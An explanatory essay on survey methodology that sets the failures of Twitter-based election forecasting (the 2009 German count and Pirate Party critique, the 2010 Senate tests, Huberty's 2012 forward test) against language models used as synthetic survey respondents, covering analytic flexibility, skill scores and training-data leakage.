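# What the failures of Twitter election forecasting teach about synthetic survey respondents

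## Survey samples and the two proposed substitutes

A survey questions a small part of a population to estimate what the whole population thinks or how it will vote. Doing this well takes time and money, and researchers have proposed two cheaper substitutes. The first was Twitter (now X). From 2010 on, several groups reported that they could recover election results or poll figures by counting or scoring posts, but most later attempts to repeat their success failed. The second is the synthetic respondent, which is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) that answers survey questions in place of a person. Recht (2026) writes in *Frontiers in Making up People* that the idea had several startups and hundreds of research papers behind it by October 2026, and admits to being baffled by its popularity.

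### What random selection buys

Both substitutes compete with the probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The pollster picks people at random, and nobody can volunteer. The great advantage of random selection, as *Modern Polling* explains, is that all of a sample's characteristics come to match the population's as the sample grows, including those nobody has thought to measure. A pollster who instead balances a sample by hand on age and sex matches the population on those two traits but can't be sure that the others match.

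Real surveys only approximate this. The American polling organisation Pew Research Center recruits a standing panel by post, which it used for the July 2026 survey described in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026). It draws households at random from a Postal Service file covering an estimated 90% to 98% of the population and invites the adult in each household with the next birthday. Many decline, so Pew weights the answers, counting some people more than others until the sample matches the population on known traits. If graduates make up 50% of a sample but 35% of the country, each graduate counts as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3.

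The margin of error measures the error that comes from chance in who is sampled. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and a share near one half, the margin is about 3 percentage points, so about 95 in 100 such samples would give a result within 3 points of the true share. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people.

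The formula omits three sources of error listed in Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024): people who had no chance of selection, selected people who do not take part, and wrong answers from people who misunderstood the question or misreported an opinion. With these included, the real error is often about double the stated one. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, whereas chance alone would give 5%.

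Two summary figures recur in this literature. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between estimates and true values, ignoring direction. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares each gap, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large misses more weight. Take an invented election with three parties and two forecasts:

| | Result | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
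|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 40% | 42% | 37% |
| Party B | 35% | 36% | 38% |
| Party C | 25% | 22% | 25% |
| MAE | | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| RMSE | | 2.2 points | 2.4 points |

Both forecasts have the same MAE, but Forecast 2 has the wrong winner. The MAE also depends on which parties are included. Adding three tiny parties that were forecast to get almost no votes, and got almost none, lowers the MAE of either forecast to about 1 point without improving the forecast for the parties that matter.

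### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The classic proof that making a bad sample larger doesn't fix it is the 1936 presidential poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*. The magazine had correctly predicted every presidential election from 1916 to 1932. For the 1936 poll, it mailed about 10 million straw ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back. Its final report, which History Matters reproduces, gave 1,293,669 votes to the Republican Alf Landon and 972,897 to President Franklin Roosevelt, and described the figures as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". By the formula above, the margin of error for those numbers is less than a tenth of a point. Roosevelt won 62.5% of the two-party vote, compared with 42.9% in the poll.

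*"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) attributes 13.7 points of the poll's 19.6-point error to nonresponse and 5.9 to the mailing list. Textbooks usually blame the list, which over-represented better-off people because the magazine took it largely from telephone directories and car registrations. Lusinchi used a Gallup poll from May 1937 that had asked people whether they received a *Digest* ballot and whether they sent it in. After adjusting the data to known totals, he found that owners of cars or telephones, taken together, had favoured Roosevelt. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned their ballots, compared with only a fifth of Roosevelt's.

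That split is uncertain. It rests on 764 people, whom Gallup's interviewers chose by quota rather than at random, and 64% of them claimed to have returned a ballot when the true rate was 24%. An earlier analysis of the same poll by Peverill Squire, without the adjustments, attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. But by either estimate, the magazine would have named the right winner if everyone it wrote to had replied. It failed largely because of self-selection, meaning that people decided for themselves whether to appear in the data.

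### Two ways of forecasting from tweets

Twitter users are self-selected, and their posts are not responses to a survey question. A forecaster therefore needs a rule for predicting votes from posts. Two types of rule appeared in 2010, and *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (Gayo-Avello, 2012), a sceptical survey of the field, describes both.

Counting is the simpler method. The researcher collects tweets that mention any of the parties and treats each party's share of the mentions as its predicted share of the vote, regardless of what the tweets say about it. Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues made this method famous by reporting that its mean absolute error (MAE) for the 2009 German federal election came close to that of the polls.

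Scoring is meant to account for what people wrote. O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues used a list of positive and negative words to classify tweets as positive, negative or both, then divided the number of positive tweets on a topic by the number of negative ones. Over time, this ratio correlated with polls on consumer confidence and presidential approval. It did not correlate with polls on the 2008 presidential election, and the researchers found many wrongly scored tweets when they checked by eye. The evidence on elections was therefore mixed even among the founding papers, and the more cautious of the two claimed a link with polls rather than a forecast of votes.

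### How a silicon sample is made

In silicon sampling, researchers tell a model to answer as each of many personas, which are descriptions of people drawn from a real population, and treat its answers as a survey sample. *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, introduced the method and its name, using GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Their procedure for voting was roughly as follows.

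1. Take a real respondent from an existing survey and copy out some traits. They used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters, and took up to ten traits, among them race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and state.
2. Turn the traits into a short first-person text by filling in a template ("Politically, I am a strong Republican").
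3. Put the question. For GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, this was an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for".
4. Read off the answer, or better, its probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The researchers added up the probabilities of all the spellings that meant Trump, did the same for Clinton, and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. If Trump's spellings had 0.36 between them and Clinton's 0.24, the persona would have a 0.36/0.60 = 60% chance of a Trump vote.
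5. Repeat for every respondent and average the results, weighting each persona where the survey's own mix of people needs correcting.

The template loses some detail. In a companion study of how people describe the two parties, it labeled everyone aged 25 to 39 "middle-aged" and everyone over 60 "very old".

The reasoning behind the last step matters for everything that follows. The overall vote is a sum over kinds of people:

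P(vote) = Σ P(vote | traits) × P(traits)

A model's training text over-represents some kinds of people, so its own P(traits), the share of people with each set of traits, is wrong. Silicon sampling replaces it with the P(traits) from a good survey. How people with given traits vote still comes entirely from the model, and the researchers say the method works only as long as the model gets this right.

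### What the first silicon samples showed

*Out of One, Many* appeared online in September 2022 and in the journal *Political Analysis* the following February. Its central test compared the votes GPT-3 generated with those ANES respondents reported in three presidential elections. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 comparison tested it on an election that text could not have covered.

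| Election | Republican share, ANES | Republican share, GPT-3 | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 1.3 points | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 4.5 points | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 6.0 points | 0.94 |

The correlations are tetrachoric, which means they measure how closely two yes-or-no answers go together by assuming that each answer splits a continuous leaning in two. The maximum is 1. The correlations are high overall and within most subgroups. The clear exception is pure independents, whose votes GPT-3 matched poorly, especially in 2020.

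The gap, though, grows along with the correlation. In the year with the highest correlation, it reaches 6 points in one candidate's share, or 12 points in the lead. The correlation depends on whether the model gives Republican votes to the right people, and it can stay high even when the total Republican share is wrong. The personas also included party and ideology, which helps the correlation because anyone who follows American politics could guess most votes from these.

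Two other studies went beyond voting. In one, 2,107 silicon respondents and their human counterparts each listed words describing Republicans and Democrats, and 2,873 hired raters judged the lists. The raters thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists. They were somewhat better at guessing the writer's party from the human lists (59.5% against 52.2%, with 33% expected by chance). In the other study, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven ANES questions and predicted the answer to the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human data by 0.026 on average.

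Argyle and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had a high degree of "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in its output mirrored those in human groups. They limited the finding to American politics and did not claim to simulate any particular individual. They mainly had preparatory uses in mind, such as trying out question wordings and choosing hypotheses before paying for human subjects. But they also wrote that such models could be used in the absence of human data, and later, bolder proposals build on that suggestion.

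### Digital twins and fine-tuned models

A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from a long record of what one real person has said, rather than from ten traits. Twin-2K-500, a data set that *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) cites, holds the answers of over 2,000 people to over 500 questions. Another project interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each interview. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants were when reproducing their own answers two weeks later. Digital twins have a harder aim than silicon sampling because each twin should match its own person, not just a group average.

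In fine-tuning, the researcher trains a finished model further on past survey data, adjusting its internal numbers so that its answers come closer to those that real groups gave. A persona can then be as short as before, because the prompt no longer has to supply the survey information.

The loosest methods do not base personas on real respondents. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), from the blog of a German research centre, describes a study that had models produce whole batches of respondents from a single prompt, or invent a varied set of personas and expand it into a larger sample. Both methods skip step 1 of the recipe above, so the sample is no longer linked to a known population.

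### Why the substitutes appeal

The obvious reason to survey a model instead of people is that it costs less. Running the word-list study on GPT-3 cost $29. For its July 2026 survey, Pew Research Center offered each of 3,554 respondents between $5 and $15, so the incentives alone came to between about $18,000 and $53,000. A model also answers within minutes, and researchers can give it a questionnaire of any length as often as they like.

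The other reason is that survey samples have visible weaknesses. The cumulative response rate of that Pew survey was 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. This looks alarming next to the *Literary Digest*'s 24%, and it can make a poll seem like half a model already, heavily dependent on its weights. But random recruitment and careful weighting still help a lot, so the low response rate makes the substitutes look better than they are. When Pew Research Center checked a 2021 survey against government benchmarks, the average difference was 4 percentage points. When Pew tried synthetic surveys with digital twins, Smith (2026) reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that they estimated the public mood poorly.

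Forecasting elections from tweets failed for several separate reasons, and we need evidence to tell whether each one also applies to language models. Forecasters using tweets had no list of people to sample from, whereas a silicon sample can take one from a good survey. But a tweet usually came from somebody with an opinion, while a synthetic answer is a guess about what somebody would say.

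## Results that depend on the researcher's choices

Forecasting an election from Twitter and surveying synthetic respondents both require many small decisions. Researchers have analytic flexibility when different defensible choices can lead them to different results from the same data.

Analytic flexibility can affect results without any fraud. A researcher may run a single analysis in good faith, having chosen it because it looked sensible given the results so far. The problem is also separate from sampling error, so a larger sample does not reduce it and margins of error do not include it.

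Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, traces the worry to psychology in 2011, when Simmons and colleagues showed that undisclosed choices could make false positives unexpectedly common. The best-known case in Twitter forecasting also came to light in 2011.

### The German election of 2009

For *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) collected 104,003 tweets posted between 13 August and 19 September 2009, ahead of the German federal election on 27 September. They counted 102,666 mentions of six parties and compared each party's share of the mentions with its share of the votes cast for those six parties. The mean absolute error (MAE) was 1.65 percentage points. In a longer version, *Election Forecasts With Twitter* (2011), they reported that the MAEs of six polling institutes ranged from 1.1 to 1.7 points.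 They concluded that Twitter was "a valid real-time indicator of political sentiment".

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the analysis with tweets they had collected themselves. For the same dates and parties, they found 178,825 mentions, 74% more than Tumasjan and colleagues. Jungherr and colleagues couldn't explain the difference because the original team had not described how it collected its tweets. The new shares still fit the election result, with an MAE of 1.51. But the two teams' shares differed by 2.18 points on average, so changing how tweets were collected moved the shares by more than either team's error.

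Then Jungherr and colleagues added a seventh party. The Pirate Party campaigned on internet issues and had very active supporters online.

| Party | Votes (six parties) | Mentions, Tumasjan | Mentions, Jungherr | Votes (seven parties) | Mentions, Jungherr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 29.0% | 30.1% | 28.6% | 28.4% | 18.6% |
| CSU | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| SPD | 24.5% | 26.6% | 22.6% | 24.0% | 14.7% |
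| FDP | 15.5% | 17.3% | 17.2% | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| The Left | 12.7% | 12.4% | 12.7% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Greens | 11.4% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Pirates | | | | 2.1% | 34.8% |
| MAE | | 1.65 points | 1.51 points | | 9.4 points |

The Pirates got 34.8% of the mentions, enough to win the election if mentions had been votes, but only 2.1% of the vote. Because shares have to add up to 100%, overestimating the Pirates by 32.7 points meant underestimating the other six parties by about 33 points in total, and every one of them came out too low. Half of the total error is therefore in the Pirates' share and half is in the other parties' shares. The textbook *Bit by Bit* describes the original result as "too good to be true" in its section *Nonrepresentative*.

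Jungherr and colleagues also varied the dates, going back to the six original parties to keep the comparison fair.

| Tweets counted | MAE |
|---|---|
| 13 August to 19 September (the original dates) | 1.51 points |
| 20 August to 19 September | 1.62 points |
| 27 August to 19 September | 1.82 points |
| 3 to 19 September | 1.90 points |
| 10 to 19 September | 2.17 points |
| 17 to 19 September | 3.34 points |
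| 13 August to 27 September (election day) | 2.13 points |

The original dates gave the smallest error of the seven time windows. They had no obvious justification, since the window began on 13 August, an ordinary Thursday in the campaign, and ended on 19 September, a Saturday eight days before the vote. Counting up to election day is a more natural choice, but it puts the method's error outside the range of the polls it had seemed to match. The choice of dates still matters much less than the choice of parties. Even the worst window, which covers only three days, gives about a third of the error that results from including the Pirate Party.

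A reader can't tell a good method from a lucky combination of choices when the only evidence is one election whose result everyone already knew. This is true even if Tumasjan and colleagues counted only once, as they may have, and nothing here suggests that they tried other dates and hid the results.

### What leaving out the Pirates assumes

Jungherr and colleagues also argued that if mentions reflect votes, they should do so for any party, and that nothing in the counting rule makes the Pirates an exception. Before the election, people knew largely from opinion polls that the Pirates would not get into parliament. A forecaster who excludes the party for that reason is using polls to decide which parties to count, so the method is not independent of polls and adds little to them.

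They also wrote that Tumasjan and colleagues gave no criteria for their choice of parties. That criticism is a little unfair, because Tumasjan and colleagues stated in their 2010 paper that the search covered the six parties represented in the German parliament, a rule anyone can apply without looking at a poll.

However, the rule relies on the results of the previous election and in effect forecasts zero for every party outside parliament. It worked in 2009 because the same six parties got back in. At the next election, in 2013, the FDP dropped out of parliament and a new party, the AfD, came close to entering, as Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017) note in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*. So the criticism that the method borrows from polls still holds in a weaker form, because anyone forecasting from tweet counts needs another source to identify the serious contenders,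 which the tweets alone failed to do correctly in 2009.

Later researchers did not agree on better rules. In *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, Gayo-Avello (2012) found that everyone who had repeated the counting method had left out minor parties. The studies he reviewed started collecting tweets from one week to three years before the vote. He thought the successes could be due to chance or to unintentional "data dredging", searching through data until something fits. By 2017, according to Jungherr and colleagues, researchers still disagreed on whether to count all mentions, only positive ones, or the number of people who mentioned a party. *Tweets and votes, a special relationship* covers other counts for the 2009 election, including the number of users who mentioned a party in a hashtag, and reports little, if any, systematic relationship between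 these counts and the votes.

### The reply

Tumasjan and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Social Science Computer Review* with *Where there is a sea there are pirates* (2012). According to Gayo-Avello, they argued that Twitter data should complement polls rather than replace them, and that the prediction method had not been the main finding of their original paper. He found these arguments unconvincing and considered both a retreat, noting that the original paper's title contained the words "Predicting Elections with Twitter".

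He is too harsh on the first point, since the 2010 paper already said that Twitter "may complement traditional methods of political forecasting". But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a complement to polls is useful only if it adds something they lack. In the Pirates' case, the polls were needed to correct the tweets.

The second point is weaker, because whether Twitter could predict the election was one of the paper's three research questions, and the abstract presents the match between mentions and votes as a finding. In their longer version, Tumasjan and colleagues wrote that they strongly believed the result was not due to chance. They compared Twitter to a financial market, in which many people weigh up information and their individual biases cancel out. This explanation makes it harder to defend excluding the Pirates, because if it were right, a fringe party should have received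 few mentions and there would have been no need to exclude it.

### More choices in a silicon sample

A tweet counter mainly chooses parties, dates and search terms. Someone building a silicon sample has a longer list:

- **Model and version.** Different models answer the same question differently, and so can two releases of one model.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At 0 the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. Models that reason before answering often have a setting for how much reasoning to do instead.
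- **Persona fields.** The researcher may give only age and gender, or add income, education, politics and more.
- **Prompt wording and layout.** A persona can be an interview, a short biography or a list of bullet points, and the questions can come one at a time or all together.
- **Scoring.** The researcher can use the answers as they are or rescale them, and has to decide what to do when a model refuses to answer.

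Cummins tested how much such choices matter. The human data came from 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires. One measured belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve, and the other measured whether people had warmer gut feelings towards European-Americans or African-Americans. Cummins ran each of nine models at either two levels of reasoning or four temperatures, with three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of grouping the questions. Each of the 252 resulting configurations produced a synthetic version of each of the 85 people.

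Among the human respondents, belief in a just world and warmth towards European-Americans had a correlation of 0.26. Among the synthetic respondents, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the usable configurations. A researcher could have reported that people who believe in a just world feel warmer towards European-Americans, that they feel colder, or that there is no connection. Changing the temperature alone could change the conclusion. With GPT-3.5, full demographic detail and one question at a time, the correlation was 0.24 at a temperature of 1, close to the human value, but 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

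The configurations also ranked people poorly. The rank correlation between real people's scores and those of their synthetic versions (1 would be a perfect match) ranged from −0.24 to 0.40 on the just-world scale and from −0.29 to 0.22 on the gut-feelings scale. Configurations that ranked people better on just-world belief tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the scales.

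This could be peculiar to two questionnaires and 85 people, so Cummins also reran Argyle and colleagues' test of whether GPT-3 reproduced the pattern of associations between survey questions. Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 of the original respondents. Thirteen didn't give enough usable answers, partly because some models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race. In the other 53, the correlation between the synthetic and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The correlation for the original GPT-3 answers was 0.72. Leaving out those three questions made all 66 configurations usable, but the correlations then ranged more widely, from 0.01 to 0.86.

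The highest score, 0.84, warrants some caution because it came from a configuration with complete answers for fewer than 100 respondents. Among configurations with at least 100, the highest score was 0.78. How to treat incomplete answers is therefore another choice that can determine which configuration scores highest.

Randomness in the models' answers doesn't seem to explain the spread. In the first study, the configurations with the temperature set to 0 still covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78. The models tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Better models might agree with one another more, but the newer models in this set were not generally more accurate than the older ones. Analytic flexibility is therefore a problem with language models as well as with tweets, and probably a bigger one, because silicon samples are cheap and a researcher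 can easily run fifty more.

### How picking the best result inflates accuracy

Suppose a researcher tests *K* configurations against the same human data and reports the best. Each configuration's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus some luck. To keep the sum simple, assume that all of them have the same true accuracy μ, and that their luck is independent and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected score of the best one is then

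μ + *c* × σ

where *c* depends only on how many configurations the researcher tried. It is 0 for one, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. If the true accuracy is a correlation of 0.60 and σ is 0.08, a researcher who tries one configuration can expect to report 0.60. One who tries ten can expect 0.72, and one who tries a hundred can expect 0.80. The method is equally good in all three cases.

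Real configurations differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. They also share models and respondents, so their chance errors are not independent. Both facts make the inflation smaller than in this example but don't remove it.

Cummins's data show this effect. Cummins randomly split the 85 people into two halves 1,000 times, and each time used the correlation between the two scales in one half to predict the correlation in the other. Cummins then compared this prediction with those from the silicon configurations. On average, 45.4% of the configurations came closer than the human half did, so a researcher who picked one blindly would see it beat the human sample less than half the time. But in 99.7% of the splits, at least one configuration came closer, so a researcher who can choose the configuration afterwards can almost always report that a silicon sample beat a human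 one.

The most successful configuration outperformed the human half in 89% of splits. It used GPT-5 nano with no demographic information, so its success did not come from simulating particular kinds of people, as silicon sampling is meant to do.

An out-of-sample test, meaning a test on outcomes that played no part in building or choosing the method, exposes this kind of luck. Cummins chose the best configuration on one half of the people and then tried it on the other half:

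| | Half used for choosing | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two scales, humans | 0.165 | 0.357 |
| Correlation between the two scales, best configuration | 0.169 | −0.02 |
| Error | 0.003 | 0.381 |

The error grew more than a hundredfold. Roughly half of the increase came from the human figure, which changed a lot between two groups of about 40 people. The rest came from the model's figure, which moved in the opposite direction. With so few people, the test is too noisy to identify a good configuration.

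The same check went much better on the 500 election-survey respondents, where the winning configuration's match with the human pattern fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. This fits the formula, because more human data makes σ smaller, so luck raises the winning score less. Choosing among configurations is fine in itself, but it becomes misleading when the researcher reports the score from the data used for choosing, or has too little human data to choose well.

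### Whether fixing the choices in advance is a cure

Researchers can avoid this problem by making every choice before they see the results, ideally in a public plan (preregistration). In the formula, this sets *K* to 1 and *c* to 0, so the reported accuracy is right on average. If Tumasjan and colleagues had published, before the election, which parties and dates they would use, nobody could have suspected them of fitting those choices to the outcome.

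Fixing the configuration in advance works only if failures get published too. If a hundred teams each fix one configuration and only the most successful result is published, readers see the same inflated figure as if one team had tried all hundred. Gayo-Avello thought this "file drawer" effect had distorted the literature on Twitter forecasting, because researchers tend to leave negative results unpublished.

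A researcher also needs a basis for deciding which settings to fix, and for silicon samples past success is a poor guide. GPT-3.5 with full demographic detail and a temperature of 1.5 performed best in Cummins's test on the election survey. In the test with the two psychological scales, the same configuration ranked at only the 27th percentile for recovering the correlation between them. Cummins therefore recommends using human data about the question being studied to choose a configuration, then confirming the choice on data from a separate group of people. This is sound, but it uses up much of the saving, because a researcher who has to survey several hundred people to choose a silicon sample already has human survey data.

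Another option, which Cummins also recommends, is to report the results of every plausible configuration so that readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the researcher's choices. Averaging the configurations will not remove a bias if most models are biased in the same direction. The average correlation between the two scales was 0.21, close to the human 0.26, but that is a single case.

Huberty (2013), in *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, built a forecasting method on tweets from the 2010 American congressional elections. In out-of-sample tests on that year's races, it did better than predicting that incumbents would win. He then used the same algorithm, without further adjustment, to forecast the 2012 elections, and its success collapsed.

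## Forecasts made in advance and the baselines they must beat

Huberty's 2012 test was unusual because he published his forecasts before the vote. Most Twitter studies had run their methods on elections that were already over. Such a back-cast shows only that a method could have given the right answer, and a researcher who knows the result can make choices that improve the fit, such as leaving out the Pirate Party.

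Gayo-Avello wrote in 2012 that he had not found a single paper predicting a future result, and summed up the literature as "It's not prediction at all!" In his meta-analysis of the same year, he counted 14 attempts to predict elections from tweets. Half had succeeded, and researchers had written up all 14 after the vote. He thought the file-drawer effect, in which negative results go unpublished, led readers to expect positive results and forced anyone with a negative one to argue against what looked like a settled view. A forecast published in advance can't be withheld for being wrong, because people see it before anyone knows whether it is right.

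### Six Senate races in 2010

In *How (Not) To Predict Elections*, Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello tested two methods that others had reported as successful, counting and scoring, on six close US Senate races in 2010. They had 234,697 tweets for the Massachusetts special election in January and, for five races in November, 13,019 tweets from a random sample of Twitter's traffic in the week before the vote.

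They had to adapt the scoring method, because a ratio of positive to negative tweets is not a vote share. Each positive word in a tweet added a point and each negative word subtracted one, and the total determined whether the tweet was classified as positive, negative or neutral. To predict a candidate's share, they added the number of positive tweets about that candidate to the number of negative tweets about the opponent, then divided the sum by the number of positive and negative tweets about either candidate.

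The table gives the Democrat's share of the vote for the two main candidates.

| Race | Result | Tweet counts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 47.6% | 53.9% (wrong winner) | 46.5% |
| Colorado | 50.9% | 26.3% (wrong winner) | 63.3% |
| Nevada | 53.1% | 51.2% | 48.4% (wrong winner) |
| California | 54.1% | 57.9% | 47.8% (wrong winner) |
| Kentucky | 44.3% | 4.7% | 43.1% |
| Delaware | 58.6% | 32.1% (wrong winner) | 38.8% (wrong winner) |
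| Winners picked | | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| MAE | | 17.1 points | 7.6 points |

Tossing a coin would also pick three winners on average. But a forecast that picks the right winner can have a larger error than one that picks the wrong winner. In Kentucky, tweet counts picked the right winner with an error of almost 40 points, while in California the sentiment method picked the wrong winner with an error of 6.3 points.

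Massachusetts also shows how easily a forecast made after the election can go wrong. Across all the tweets collected, the Republican Scott Brown had 53.3% of the mentions, close to his 51.9% of the vote. But the collection ran past election day, and a third of Brown's mentions came in the ten hours after voting, when people were talking about his win. In the six days before the election, his opponent had more mentions. A researcher who didn't separate the tweets by date could have reported an accurate prediction that was partly based on tweets about the result.

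### Why chance is the wrong comparison

A success rate means little until we know how well a simple rule would have done. In American congressional elections, the obvious rule is to predict that the incumbent will win. According to Metaxas and colleagues, incumbents who ran won 91.6% of their races in 2008 and 84.5% in 2010, a year of unusual discontent. Incumbents ran in three of the six Senate races above (Colorado, Nevada and California) and won all three. Tweet counts predicted two of those wins, and sentiment predicted one.

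Some success rates that seem impressive are ordinary by this rule. After the 2010 elections, Facebook reported a success rate of 74% in House races and 81% in Senate races, both below the incumbents' 84.5%. A method based on Google searches correctly predicted 81% of one group of races in 2008 but only 34% of the same group in 2010.

The boldest claim came from a sociologist at Indiana University, who wrote in the *Washington Post* that his team's Twitter data had predicted the winner in 404 of 406 competitive House races. A reply on the political science site Good Authority noted that, in the team's own graph, many Republicans with more than half of the tweets had lost. Roll Call (2013), a newspaper that covers Congress, reported that more than 90% of House members seeking re-election had won in 19 of the previous 23 elections, so even a true success rate in the nineties would be unremarkable.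 Well-known incumbents attract more tweets than their challengers, so forecasters can pick winners from tweet counts just because the counts reflect who is already in office.

### Skill scores

A skill score puts the comparison with a baseline into one number:

skill = 1 − (error of the method ÷ error of the baseline)

A perfect method scores 1, a method as good as the baseline scores 0, and a method worse than the baseline scores below 0. The method's error and the baseline's error must cover the same contests and use the same measure.

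Gayo-Avello proposed a baseline for vote shares that anyone can calculate: assume every party will get the same share as in the previous election. He calculated the baseline's mean absolute error (MAE) for each election in the literature, and the skill scores below are based on his figures.

| Election | MAE, last result | MAE, tweet counts | Skill | MAE, sentiment | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
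| US president 2008 (some states) | 5.86 | 15.87 | −1.71 | 13.10 | −1.24 |
| Germany 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | 0.56 | | |
| US Senate 2010 (six races) | 8.85 | 17.12 | −0.93 | 7.58 | 0.14 |
| Ireland 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 0.11 | 3.67 | 0.41 |
| Singapore 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | −0.56 | | |
| Dutch Senate 2011 | 2.38 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 2.00 | 0.16 |

Tweet counts beat the previous election's result as a forecast in three elections and did worse in three, and the losses are mostly larger than the gains. The gain in Germany depends on leaving out the Pirate Party. Sentiment beat the same baseline in three elections out of four, but the Irish study trained its method on polls for the same election, and the Dutch study used polls to correct for its users' political leanings. The third gain, a score of 0.14, did not rely on polls and came from a method that picked three of six winners.

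The score also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The German tweet count has a skill of 0.56 against the previous result, 0.03 against the least accurate of the six polling institutes, and −0.50 against the most accurate. A forecast meant to replace polls should be compared with polls. The previous result is easy to beat when many voters have changed their minds, although tweet counts failed to beat it in half of these elections.

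The same calculation can show how much tweets add to other information. *The Party Is Over Here* (Livne, Simmons and colleagues, 2011) studied nearly 700 candidates in the 2010 midterms, using the candidates' own tweets rather than the public's. According to Gayo-Avello, a model without Twitter data, using information such as party and incumbency, picked 81.5% of winners. Adding what the candidates wrote raised this to 83.8%, so errors fell from 18.5% to 16.2%, a skill of 0.12. The 88.0% in the paper's abstract would give a skill of 0.35, but it also uses data on who followed whom.

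Those gains might be real, but they come from one election that was already over. Metaxas and colleagues also point out that the same paper reports 49 correct calls in 63 races, or about 78%. That is lower than the accuracy of the model without Twitter, though the two figures may not cover the same races.

### Huberty's forward test

The best test of whether such gains last is to use the same method, unchanged, on the next election. Huberty had trained his algorithm on word pairs in tweets about the 2010 House candidates to learn which phrases went with winning. For 2012, he released his code in advance and published new forecasts every day. His only change to the code was a late fix for a programming error that had corrupted the last few days of forecasts.

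| Election and party holding the seat | Races | Correct, algorithm | Correct, incumbency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Democratic | 200 | 86% | 69% |
| 2010, Republican | 113 | 99% | 98% |
| 2012, Democratic | 159 | 85% | 90% |
| 2012, Republican | 189 | 90% | 91% |
| 2012, new seats | 21 | 67% | |

Excluding new seats, the algorithm's skill relative to the incumbency baseline fell from about 0.55 in 2010 to about −0.3 in 2012. Almost all of its advantage in 2010 had come from predicting which Democrats would lose. Some of the most useful phrases were about that year's health care reform, and they did not help in 2012.

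The 2010 figures already came from an out-of-sample test, since Huberty had held back some data from training. But the held-back races were part of the same election as the training data, with the same issues and national mood. Testing on races from the same election can detect overfitting to particular districts, but not to conditions specific to that year.

Huberty also tested simpler methods and found that a statistically significant link between tweets and votes can be almost useless for forecasting. He predicted each Republican's vote share from the party's previous share in the district, with and without the Republican's share of tweets. Tweet share was a statistically significant predictor, but including it reduced the typical error only from 9.3 to 9.2 points. In 2012, this model picked 53% of the winners in races decided by 10 points or less, barely better than chance.

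### Training-data leakage

A back-cast is weak evidence for a tweet-counting method and even weaker evidence for a language model, which may have been trained on text that reports the result. Tweets posted before an election can't contain its result, so if collection stops in time, knowledge of the outcome can affect the back-cast only through the researcher's choices. Other people can check those choices by trying different ones.

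A language model's training data may already contain the results it is tested on, a problem called training-data leakage. Suppose a researcher tests a current model on the 2016 election with a persona who is 60, white and from Ohio. The training data almost certainly includes Ohio's result and exit polls by age and race. It may also include published tables from the survey that supplied the persona. If the model then gives the right share of Trump votes, it may have inferred how such people vote or reproduced the published figures.

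The usual precautions don't help much. Setting aside half of the respondents doesn't help if the model's training text covers all of them, and telling the model to answer as if it were October 2016 doesn't remove what it has learned since. Companies rarely publish their training text, so outsiders can't check it for the answers. A researcher can use an old model whose training stopped before the election, but that tests only the old model. Otherwise, the researcher has to wait for a future event or use unpublished data.

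GPT-3's 2020 election test met this requirement because the model's training text predated the vote. The model's error in the Republican share was larger for 2020 than for 2012 or 2016, whose results its training text could have included. Leakage would produce this pattern, but three elections are too few to rule out other explanations.

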